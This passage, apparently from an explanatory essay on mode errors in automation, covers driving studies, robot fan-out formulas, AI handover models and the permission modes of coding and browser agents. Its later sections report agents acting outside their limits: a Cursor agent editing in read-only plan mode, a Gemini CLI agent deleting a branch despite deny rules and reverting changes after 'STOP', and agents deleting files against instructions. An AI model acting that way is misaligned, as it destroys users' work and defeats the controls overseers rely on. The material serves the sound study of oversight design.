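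Having more modes also seems to lead to more errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2.

### Confusion or deliberate neglect

Drivers who stop watching the road in Level 2 may know that they should be watching. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people during an hour in a driving simulator. Participants monitored the system much less in Level 2, and their monitoring declined further the longer it worked reliably. In interviews afterwards, more than half said they had known that the car was in Level 2 and needed monitoring, but had neglected to monitor it. These answers depend on memory, and some participants may have worked out the mode only later, but they suggest that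 mode errors explain the behaviour of fewer than half of the participants.

Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that researchers too often infer confusion from behaviour alone. A driver who answers a text message in Level 2 may believe the car is in Level 3, or may have decided that the message matters more. A confused driver may also do the right thing by chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of drivers mistake Level 2 for Level 3, and 80% of those drivers look away for long periods. Of the 90% who know the mode, 30% also look away for long periods. Then 35% of all drivers look away (8% + 27%), but only 23% of those who look away are confused (8 ÷ 35). A researcher who counted every inattentive driver as confused would report a confusion rate of 35% instead of 10%.

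*Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020) proposes one way to avoid this error, which is to measure knowledge and behaviour separately. It distinguishes knowing what each mode does from knowing which one is active. A driver might know that Level 2 needs constant watching but think the car is in Level 3, or recognise the Level 2 symbol without knowing what Level 2 requires. The behavioural part of the method covers how drivers divide their attention and how well they can control the situation. In 2025, Plum and Shi knew of no standard way to measure mode awareness in cars. Their *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (2026) was still in progress in April 2026.

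Records of everyday driving also show what drivers did but not which mode they thought the car was in. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) examined a year of data from 50 people who drove their own partly automated cars. The automation was in use during 47 of 235 safety-critical events, and drivers were misusing it in 57% of those 47, for example by taking their hands off the wheel or doing something else. These counts do not show whether automation made driving more or less dangerous, because that comparison requires knowing how much of the driving people did with it on.

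There is therefore no reliable general figure for how often drivers misjudge what the car is handling. In the road study by Kim and colleagues, some drivers made this mistake even after the modes had been explained to them. The simulator study shows that using inattention to measure such mistakes greatly overstates how common they are.

### Knowing who is in control but being slow to act

A driver can know she is in control and still not be ready to drive. After ten minutes of reading, she needs to find out how fast the car is going, what is in the next lane and whether the traffic ahead is slowing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988 as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) lists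 mode confusion and delayed takeover as separate problems.

The two problems need different remedies. A clear sign that the car has returned to manual control might correct a driver who thinks it is still steering, but she would still not know what is in the next lane. An earlier warning would give her time to look. At 80 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs three seconds to take in the traffic travels about 67 metres before she is ready to act.

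Mode confusion can also slow a takeover. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is in Level 3 may stop watching the road, so when she discovers the mistake, she has to work out what the traffic is doing as well as take control.

Eye movements give some idea of how drivers catch up when they take over from automation. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) measured how soon drivers in a simulator looked at different places. They looked at the speedometer soonest when driving manually, later during takeovers, and latest when the automation was driving. They looked at the mirror soonest during takeovers. Drivers who are taking over seem to check their surroundings in a different order from drivers who already have control, but the order of their glances doesn't show when they understood the situation well enough to act.

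Some systems avoid a complete handover by letting the driver and the automation steer together, an arrangement called haptic shared control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared it with traded control, in which control passes between the driver and the automation. In a simulator, 24 people overtook other vehicles on a two-way road. The automation sometimes failed without warning, and they had to act to avoid a crash. The more the drivers' steering forces conflicted with the automation's, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them.

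Shared control is somewhat like the held pedal in the vi experiments, because drivers can feel through their hands what the automation is doing. They may therefore notice a failure sooner than they would by watching a display, but their feeling that the car understands them is not evidence that they do notice sooner.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robots add another difficulty, because one person may supervise several and has to regain the picture each time she turns from one to another. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots a person can handle from how much attention each one needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two times involved. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance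 falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person is then expected to need to bring it back to its best performance. The number of similar, independent robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out (FO), is at most:

FO = NT/IT + 1

While one robot works alone for its neglect time (NT), the operator can attend to NT/IT others, where IT is the interaction time each one needs. Including the first robot, she can handle at most NT/IT + 1. If each robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the limit is 13 robots.

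A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle. Slowing the robot down increases its neglect time and therefore its fan-out, but the robot also takes longer to reach its target.

The simple formula can also hide the cost of switching. Crandall and colleagues describe a "switching interval" in which the operator has turned back to a robot but does not yet understand its situation, so its performance may keep falling. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) add the time a machine waits because the operator is busy elsewhere or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If C is the time needed to regain the picture and W is this waiting time, the formula becomes:

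FO = NT/(IT + C + W) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell include C in the interaction time, but writing it separately makes its effect easier to see. With the same invented figures for NT and IT:

| Case | Calculation | Maximum number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| No switching cost or waiting | 12/1 + 1 | 13 |
| 30 seconds to regain the picture | 12/1.5 + 1 | 9 |
| The same, plus 90 seconds of waiting | 12/3 + 1 | 5 |

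If switching takes half as long as the interaction itself, the operator can handle a third fewer additional robots, however long each can work alone. Because the proportion is the same for every team, the operator of a large team loses more robots.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. The software ranged from a text table of the schedule to a system that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including the waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, with the smallest reduction for the most automated version.

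Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because operators had apparently not noticed a problem. The researchers assumed a problem was unnoticed if the operator did nothing while a drone needed help. Some operators may have noticed it and been deciding what to do, so these figures could be too high. Comparisons between versions of the software are uncertain because only three people used each one.

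One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which is a risk for any overseer who works from plans and summaries. These operators could miss that a drone needed help even if they knew which mode it was in.

The experiment could not measure C because the software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she had understood its problem. The time she needed to understand the drone's situation again therefore could not be separated from the time she needed to solve the problem. Cummings and Mitchell call the first of these a switching cost and say that its share of the total delay is unclear.

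*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common formulas for estimating how many robots a person can handle and found that both overestimate the number. The actual number falls further below the maximum the more the operator misjudges what the robots can do.

What prompts an operator to switch may also matter. In the two experiments in *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms*, people did worse than predicted when the system directed them to a particular robot. This may be because people switch better when they choose to. A permission prompt from an AI agent also directs a person's attention, but these experiments did not involve overseeing AI agents.

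### When to take control back from an AI agent

In fan-out calculations, the moment when a machine needs help is taken as given. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use a mathematical model to study when a person should step in during a single task. The model has two regimes. In the first, a human directs the work with the AI's help and decides how carefully to check it. In the second, the AI works autonomously with almost no checking. The human-directed regime costs more to run but prevents more errors.

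The model assumes that errors tend to cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a file may base its next several decisions on what it thinks the file contains. In the simulations, the rate of errors is:

error rate = baseline + (1 − e) × remaining effect of earlier errors

Here e is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Each error raises the rate for a while, and checking weakens this effect without removing the baseline. Yan and colleagues found some support for clustering in records of real agents, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. Across 78 coding sessions held out for testing, a model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than a model that did not.

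Switching has two costs in the model. Each handover carries a fixed fee of 0.20, in the same abstract units as the project's value. The controller also chooses how urgently to seek a handover, by setting a rate ν between 0 and 4, and pays 0.15ν² per unit of time for that urgency. The handover then happens at a random moment, after an average wait of 1/ν. Let D be how much more the project would be worth under the other regime. The controller gains ν(D − 0.20) per unit of time and pays 0.15ν², so the best rate is:

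ν = (D − 0.20)/0.30

If the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 4, the controller uses the nearest limit. With D = 0.50, the rate is 1, so the average wait is one unit of time in a project that lasts eight. If D is 0.20 or less, the controller does not seek a handover, even if the other regime is slightly better.

This formula requires full knowledge of the simulation, which a real supervisor would not have. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a controller that saw only the project's progress, the AI's recommendations while it was in control, and the errors so far. The scores combine the project's value with all the costs and risks, and higher (less negative) is better:

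| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Switching with full knowledge | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | not applicable |
| Human in control throughout | not applicable | −96.0 |

Switching in response to recent errors did better than leaving either the AI or the human in control throughout. But when the human started in control, the learned policy that did not use the timing of errors scored worse than never handing over control.

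The best amount of human control depended heavily on assumptions such as how strongly errors cause more errors. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if this effect was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. A larger penalty for handovers made the controller stay longer in whichever regime it started in. This resembles the robot study in which some people took a longer route to avoid slow mode switches. It also suggests that when stepping in takes time or effort, the initial setting has a lasting effect on how much oversight an agent gets.

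All these results come from simulations of when a human should take over, with no human participants. The controller always has correct information about who is in control, so it cannot make a mode error. The simulated human can work at full ability immediately after taking over, and the penalty for switching is the same after a minute away as after an hour. If people need longer to understand the situation again after a longer absence, a fixed penalty set for short absences will be too small for long ones.

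The controller also detects every error as soon as it occurs, whereas unnoticed problems seem to have caused most of the delay in the drone experiment. Yan and colleagues expect that slower detection would let errors build up before a takeover and could make it worth keeping a human in control for longer.

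## The modes of AI agent interfaces

Yan and colleagues' simulated controller always has correct information about who is in control, but the overseer of a real AI agent has to remember this or read it from a label. In Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that developers can run in a terminal, the label is a few words in the status bar, such as "manual mode on" or "accept edits on". Claude Code has six permission modes. In one of them, auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

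The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It shows what each mode does with an edit to an ordinary project file, with a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) and with a typed request, assuming that the user has added no rules of their own:

| Mode | File edit | Shell command | "Delete the old test files" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | asks first | asks first, unless the command only reads | asks before deleting |
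| Accept edits | goes ahead | goes ahead with seven common file commands, including deletion; asks before most others | deletes without asking |
| Plan | blocks it until the user approves a plan | sends it to the classifier or asks, unless it only reads | writes a plan for the deletion |
| Auto | goes ahead | sends it to the classifier, unless it only reads | leaves the decision to the classifier |
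| Don't ask | refuses | refuses, unless it only reads | refuses |
| Bypass permissions | goes ahead | goes ahead, with a few exceptions | deletes without asking |

An overseer who thinks the session is in Manual mode when it is in accept edits mode could lose the files through a mode error. She could also lose them while knowing the mode, because the name "accept edits" suggests that only edits go ahead, and she may not realise that the mode also covers deleting files inside the project. That would be a mistake in Norman's sense, and a clearer label for the current mode would not prevent it unless the label also explained what the mode does.

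In auto mode, the result is harder to predict. By default, the classifier blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. A user can clear many of these blocks by typing an approval, but the approval has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. "Delete the old test files" may or may not be specific enough.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic has since extended this default to every plan.

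### Similar names, different limits

Other agents offer a similar choice. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") lists three modes for its coding agent, Codex. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three for the agent in the Cursor code editor, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three for an agent that works in a web browser:

| Product | A person approves | Software reviews | Nobody reviews |
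|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Auto | Bypass permissions |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Auto-review | Full access |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Auto-review | Run Everything |
| Claude in Chrome | Manually approve | Automatically approve | Skip all approvals |

Modes in the same column can behave differently. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits. In Codex's Ask for approval mode, the agent edits files in the workspace and runs routine local commands, and asks only before using the internet or leaving the workspace. A developer who moves from Claude Code to Codex and waits to approve each edit would find the edits already made.

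Codex also has separate settings for the sandbox and the approval policy, which a single mode often combines. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can reach, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that turning on Auto-review changes the reviewer but leaves the sandbox as it was. A user who forgets that Auto-review is on is therefore wrong about who checks the agent's requests, but not about what the agent can reach without making a request.

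In *Make auto-run a toggle instead of a mode*, a user of Cursor's command-line version asked for a similar separation. Auto-run appeared as a mode beside plan, debug, ask and agent, so the user could not stay in ask mode and let commands run automatically. Four kinds of work, each with auto-run on or off, make eight combinations, but a selector that lists auto-run as a fifth mode offers only five choices. Claude Code's modes also mix kinds of work with forms of approval. Plan mode sets the kind of work and the others mainly set who approves it, so a user who leaves plan mode also has to choose a form of approval.

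### Who can change the mode

In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to move through Claude Code's modes. Where auto mode is available, the order is Manual, accept edits, plan, auto and back to Manual. Shift+Tab starts auto mode without asking for confirmation. The user can also change modes by answering a prompt. When Claude asks to run a shell command in Manual or accept edits mode, one possible answer both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Approving a plan ends plan mode, and the user's answer determines the next mode.

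All these modes are latched, and some choices outlast the session. In September 2026, Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor normally started a new conversation in the mode the user had last picked, if that was Manual, accept edits or auto. The desktop app saved a choice for each folder. A user might therefore need to remember a mode they chose last week, or look at the label, to know how today's session will behave.

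Asking the agent to change the mode has different effects in different products. In Claude Code, a request in the chat does not change the permission mode. Cursor recommends asking its agent to change the approval settings. For example, a user can tell the agent that every command for Amazon's cloud service needs approval, and the agent writes this rule into a settings file.

Some agents can suggest a mode change themselves. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes how the agent in CoCo Desktop can propose switching to a read-only planning mode when a task seems to need it, which the user accepts or declines. After planning, the agent can propose switching back. If the user clicks the Build button on a finished plan, the system returns to Agent mode automatically and starts work. Shift+Tab switches between only two modes in CoCo Desktop, so pressing it twice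 returns the user to the original mode, whereas two presses in Claude Code move the session two modes further on.

Claude Code can also bring back permission prompts without a command from the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the action. Suppose the classifier repeatedly blocks two commands and then allows one. It never blocks three in a row, but the 20th block, at the 29th command, brings up a prompt even though it looks like the 19 before it. To predict the prompt, the user would have to count blocks throughout the session.

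After this pause, approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. But Anthropic announced the pause as a fallback to manual approvals, so a user could easily think the session has returned to Manual mode. A user who approves the action and then waits for the next prompt has made an error of omission, because the agent is already working without asking for approval.

If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas the system described in Snowflake's *Permission modes* shows the normal approval prompt. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for an organisation. A running session then leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting and displays a notice.

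A user's failure to answer prompts can change how Claude Code treats later commands, although in a safe direction. In auto and bypass permissions modes, a command to delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory, normally brings up a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user does nothing, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and refuses such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

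Leaving auto mode can have a less obvious effect on allow rules, which users write to let matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one allow rule for shell commands. A rule that allows every Python command is very broad, because a Python script can do almost anything. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets such rules aside so that the classifier can review the commands. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, still apply.

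When the user leaves auto mode, the broad rules take effect again. Suppose a developer who has allowed every Python command switches from auto to Manual to supervise more closely. The classifier was reviewing the Python commands in auto mode, but the restored rule now lets them run with no prompt and no classifier. The developer needs to know the rules as well as the mode to predict what will happen.

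### Running the machine and the user's model side by side

Engineers can search for such surprises systematically. They describe how the system changes state and how a user thinks it does. A program then runs both descriptions on the same inputs and searches for a sequence that makes them disagree. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner as its example.

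The example comes from a simulated flight in which the crew had to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude and armed the function that would stop the climb there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and nothing remained to stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain noticed.

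Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode for climbing or holding altitude and whether the stopping function was armed. The pilot's model needed only one, whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The two agree if this condition always holds:

pilot expects a stop = (stopping function is armed, or levelling off has begun)

A program tried the possible events in different orders and found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second. After Rushby applied a repair that other researchers had proposed, the program found two more disagreements. With those resolved, it checked all seven remaining states and found no error. Rushby did not know whether the description matched a real MD-88 in every detail, and meant it to demonstrate the method.

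The displays also matter. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who described an autopilot that left pilots unable to predict what some of their actions would do. Paying closer attention to the display would not be enough to solve this problem.

The same comparison works for Claude Code's mode cycle. Number the n modes in the cycle from 0 to n − 1, and let a be the actual mode and b the mode that the user believes is active. After p presses of Shift+Tab, they become:

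actual mode = (a + p) mod n

believed mode = (b + p) mod n

Here "mod n" means that counting starts again at 0 after the last mode. Each press moves both numbers forward by one, so the gap between them never changes. If a user is wrong about the mode and presses from memory, she will still be wrong after any number of presses.

Suppose she believes that the session is in Manual mode and presses twice to reach plan mode, expecting Claude to propose changes without making them:

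| Actual mode at the start | Result where auto mode is available | Result where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | plan | plan |
| Accept edits | auto | Manual |
| Plan | Manual | accept edits |
| Auto | accept edits | not applicable |

Ending up in Manual mode does little harm, because the first edit brings up a prompt that reveals the error. Ending up in auto or accept edits mode is worse, because Claude can change files while the user waits for a plan.

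The case in the last row may cause errors for experienced users in particular. Before August 2026, sessions normally started in Manual mode, so a developer could make a habit of pressing Shift+Tab twice to enter plan mode. If a session now starts in auto mode, the same two presses switch it to accept edits mode.

Even a user who knows the starting mode can still end up in the wrong one if they are mistaken about how the modes cycle. Someone who learned the cycle when auto mode was unavailable expects three presses from Manual to lead back to Manual. When auto mode is available, those three presses lead to auto.

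Escape in vi always leads to the same mode, whereas the mode that Shift+Tab selects depends on the current one. Typing /plan before a request or picking a mode from a menu in the desktop app is safer, because the user specifies which mode they want.

Another problem arises when Claude finishes a plan and asks for approval. Anthropic used to advise users to press Shift+Tab to leave plan mode without approving a plan. It now advises this only when no approval prompt is open, because at the prompt the same keys approve the plan and Claude starts editing. A user who presses Shift+Tab to abandon the plan just as the prompt appears could therefore approve it by accident. As with the captain's adjustment, the system changes state just before the person acts, which changes what the action does.

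Rushby also modelled forgetfulness by adding an event called "whoops", which can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. The program then found many errors. To prevent them, Rushby added a light that showed whether the stopping function was armed, and had the simulated pilot update her belief from it before every action. With the repaired design, she always predicted the result of her own actions correctly.

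Claude Code's status bar could do the same for its users. Someone who knows the cycle and reads the bar before each press will not end up in the wrong mode through forgetting. But the simulated pilot looks at the light every time, whereas the airline pilots in the 737 experiment often did not check the label. The method finds sequences that can cause confusion, but how often people produce them depends on attention and memory, which this kind of model largely leaves out.

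### What the label leaves out

An autopilot in vertical speed mode follows a fixed rule to hold a rate of climb, but a permission mode works partly by instructing a language model, which may not follow the instructions perfectly. Plan mode, for example, tells Claude to investigate and propose changes without making them. Claude Code normally enforces this by blocking edits, so Claude cannot change the project's files even if it tries. Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which Claude Code enforces, from instructions, which only shape what Claude tries to do.

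However, plan mode depends on the instruction alone in an interactive terminal session where the user has made bypass permissions available. Claude Code still tells Claude not to edit, but it lets an attempted edit run without a prompt. The risk during planning is:

chance of an unwanted edit = chance that Claude attempts one × chance that nothing blocks it

With enforcement, the second factor is zero for ordinary project files. Without it, the second factor is close to 1, and the user depends on Claude following the instruction. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in both cases.

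Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who switches from Manual to auto may expect fewer permission prompts but just as many questions about an unclear request. If the questions stop too, the user could assume that Claude has understood the request.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", meaning that Claude should not send code to a shared repository, the classifier blocks attempts to do so. The classifier finds this limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code removes the message when it shortens the earlier part of a long session, which it may do to save space. The mode and its label stay the same even when the limit is lost. For limits that must be guaranteed, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode.

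The mode label may differ between screens. In September 2026, a phone or web page normally showed the current mode of a local session being supervised from it, but the label did not change if someone at the terminal switched to bypass permissions. In sessions hosted by Anthropic, the mode that the terminal calls Manual was labelled "Accept edits", because file edits were approved in advance in every mode. Rushby's forgetful pilot avoids errors by trusting the light, but a remote overseer who trusts the label could wrongly conclude that the agent will ask before acting.

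### Watching and taking over in a browser

Mode names in browser agents can be ambiguous too. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve" means that the user approves a plan and a list of websites. Claude then acts within them and needs further approval only for certain sensitive actions. In the newer panel, there is no plan to approve, and Claude needs approval before each action. The same label therefore refers to mostly coarse monitoring in the older panel and fine-grained intervention in the newer one.

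Some limits are the same in every mode. Claude asks before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases. These limits lower d in the earlier model of mode errors, since someone who is wrong about the mode and asks Claude to buy a ticket will not get an unwanted purchase.

A browser also lets a person do part of the work directly. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguished interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user operates the browser or completes a step. An agent may have half-finished an action when the user interrupts, so designers must decide whether it should stop at once or complete the step. A person who takes over needs to know whether the agent completed the step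 or left it unfinished.

AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could take control and hand it back, and that the agent could also give control to the user. If the agent asked for feedback and received none, it could go ahead anyway in some cases, whereas Claude Code refuses a dangerous deletion if the user doesn't reply. A user who took over to type a password and forgot to hand control back might wait for the agent while the agent waited for the user.

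OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain websites. Spur, a software company, reports that OpenAI has since retired the agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a similar safeguard in the company's Atlas browser, where the agent pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching.

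Watch mode is unusual because the way a person supervises is part of the system's state. An overseer of Claude Code can stop watching without changing any setting. An agent that works on a banking site only while its user watches is closer to a held mode, and if the user looks away, the safe result is a pause. But watch mode is meant to secure the user's attention, which is much harder to detect than a foot on a pedal. Feng and colleagues warn that a user who is required to watch may still become complacent or distracted, and that triggering watch mode too often would keep interrupting the work.

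## Failures of control reported by users of AI coding agents

Rushby's method can find key presses that would mislead a user of Claude Code, but it can't show whether they have misled anyone. Bug reports offer some evidence. Developers who lose files or find unwanted changes sometimes describe the incident on GitHub, a site for sharing code and discussing problems with it, and attach logs and settings.

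In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used such reports to reconstruct 30 episodes in which a user's control over a coding agent failed. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 involved OpenAI's Codex and four involved Google's Gemini CLI. In each episode, the user had let the agent continue without asking again. Yan compared what the user had relied on in doing so with what the software enforced.

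### Thirty episodes

Yan retrieved 1,161 public reports dated between January 2025 and September 2026. A script flagged 608 that seemed to describe a consequential action, an expectation of control, or an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports that were not already in the study, plus 16 from an earlier search. Yan included 28 of these 106 reports, which described 30 episodes because one discussion contained three people's accounts.

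| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user did not know that the software could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved code changes |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes after the user had asked to see a list first |
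| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | An agent deleted a Git branch (a separate line of work on the code) despite rules against it |

These counts can't be read as rates because Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases and left 510 promising reports unread. When the reading stopped, each batch of 30 reports was still turning up four or five new technical problems. Yan did the coding alone and skipped a planned recheck of about a fifth of the episodes. An AI assistant suggested codes and drafted case notes, but Yan made the final decisions. In 12 episodes, the only evidence for what went wrong inside the software is the user's account. The study shows that hidden limits and broken controls both occur, but a different selection of reports could have given a ratio very different from 17 to 3.

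No user described noticing the problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. The sample was unlikely to include users who noticed in time and prevented the action, because Yan included a report only if the agent's action, or a change in the state of its controls, had real consequences.

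Users who stepped in often failed to regain control. Interventions contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in eight. In five episodes nobody intervened, and in three the result is unknown. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but ran a Git command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. A Codex user pressed Continue after reviewing a safety block, and the logs recorded 15 identical failures.

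Some users then had trouble working out what the agent had already done. In one group of Codex reports, resuming an interrupted task made the display jump back to an older point in the conversation, although the later work was still saved. A user who trusted the display could have repeated finished work. Students in the UNRAVEL experiment also repeated steps after an interruption, but they had forgotten their place rather than been shown the wrong one. Users traced the Codex fault to the way it reads its saved records, and Yan confirmed in the code that Codex could not read back a usage figure saved as a decimal.

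### Which cases are mode errors?

A mode error begins with a wrong belief about which mode is active, written m in the notation used for vi. In a scope error, the user is right about the mode but wrong about E, the effect of an input in that mode. This is a mistake in Norman's sense. If the user is right about both and the software still does something else, the software has a defect.

One way to sort the cases is by what information would have prevented the surprise. An accurate label of the current mode would prevent a mode error if the user read it. A complete description of what each mode and control covers would prevent a scope error, but neither the label nor the description would help with a defect.

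| Case | What the user expected | What happened | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo mode in Claude Code | The user's own checks and project permissions stay on | Both were off for three days | Indirect mode change |
| Full access in Codex | The agent carries out deletions that the user has authorised | A hidden setting blocked them | Indirect mode change |
| Folder rules in Claude Code | The rules apply to all work in the folder | Edits made through shell commands bypassed them | Scope error |
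| Deny rules in Gemini CLI | Fourteen rules block dangerous commands | The agent deleted a branch twice | Defect |
| Environment filter in Codex | Excluded settings stay hidden from the agent | A saved copy brought them back | Defect |
| Capped schedule in Codex | A task runs 17 times | The user counted 116 runs | Defect |

Claude Code's demo mode is meant for screen sharing. In the episode Yan describes, it silently disabled the user's hooks (scripts that run automatically, for example to check a command) and project permissions, and the tool's own diagnostic reported no problem. Yan does not say what turned demo mode on. If the software turned it on by itself, this was an indirect mode change. If the user turned it on to share a screen, this was a scope error, because what surprised the user was the mode's effects.

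The Codex case is a clearer example of a hidden mode. The user had selected full access and told Codex never to ask for approval, but a policy saved for the individual task overrode the visible setting. Codex refused deletions the user had explicitly authorised and, because approval was set to "never", gave the user no way to approve them. Another user's report, *Codex Desktop Full access enabled*, describes a similar conflict, in which new chats started with a saved policy that disabled network access.

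An instruction to delete a file therefore had a different effect in the mode that applied than it would have had in the mode shown on the screen. This fits the definition of a mode error, although the user had not forgotten anything. In the earlier model of mode errors, checking always reveals the mode, but here checking the visible setting would have made a careful user more confident in a false belief.

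A Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project's subfolders, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, which did not load the rules. One command wrote an invisible character into a file, and the damage spread to the backups before the user noticed it days later. Auto mode contributed to the problem, but knowing it was on would not have helped unless the user also knew how the rules loaded.

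In the Gemini CLI case, the user understood the rules and checked that they were active. Another contributor reproduced the failure. No label or manual would have protected this user unless it included a warning that the rules did not work.

Whether a failure counts as a defect or an indirect mode change can depend on what the developers intended. The environment filter in Codex worked when a feature that saved shell snapshots was off, and failed when it was on. By the table definition, the snapshot feature created two modes. Calling the failure a defect assumes that the developers meant the filter to work in both, but the user's experience would have been the same whether or not they did.

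The five episodes that involved written instructions are harder to classify. In the deleted-notes case, the user had asked the agent to spare recent files, show the old ones and then delete them. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated message was easy to misread. The user may have overestimated how reliably an agent follows instructions, and the agent may have misunderstood the message. Neither problem involves a wrong belief about the mode.

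None of the cases that Yan describes in detail is a simple case of forgetting the mode, like typing "llll" in vi, so the 17 episodes with hidden limits cannot be counted as 17 mode errors.

### Agents that break their own mode

Sometimes the user remembers the mode correctly and the agent acts outside it. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, a user of Cursor complained that the agent in a December 2025 version kept making changes in plan mode, which was supposed to be read-only. The agent tried to install software, but the user cancelled the installation. It then tried to delete lines from a deployed file, but the command failed because it needed a password. Cursor's staff replied that they knew plan mode's limits did not always apply correctly. If the session was still in plan mode, these attempts exposed a defect.

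Later, the user reported watching the button change from "PLAN" to "AGENT" during an edit, although they had not touched it. It is unclear from the report whether the mode changed before the edit began. If it did, the new mode allowed the edit, and the user had experienced an indirect mode change. If the edit began first, the agent had violated the restrictions of plan mode, and the label changed afterwards.

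The user suspected that innocuous remarks were turning plan mode off. This is plausible because Cursor told the agent in a hidden reminder not to edit, but to go ahead if the user wanted the plan carried out. The agent therefore had to judge from ordinary conversation whether it had permission, and the user could not easily predict its judgment. An AI model wrote much of the bug report without access to Cursor's internal code, so its theories about the cause are weak evidence. The user's observation of the button is more useful. The user later reported a full week of heavy use without the problem.

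Developers have seen similar behaviour while building agents. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) first gave a single spreadsheet agent instructions for both planning and carrying out the work. It sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet in plan mode, or to edit the plan while carrying it out. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Its agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode and could not edit anything until a person intervened. Both teams moved planning to a separate agent that had no tools for editing the user's work.

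Claude Code's plan mode does not block edits in a terminal session where bypass permissions are available, so an edit during planning is not always a defect. A user who expected the mode to block edits there would have made a scope error, even though the agent had also failed to follow its instructions.

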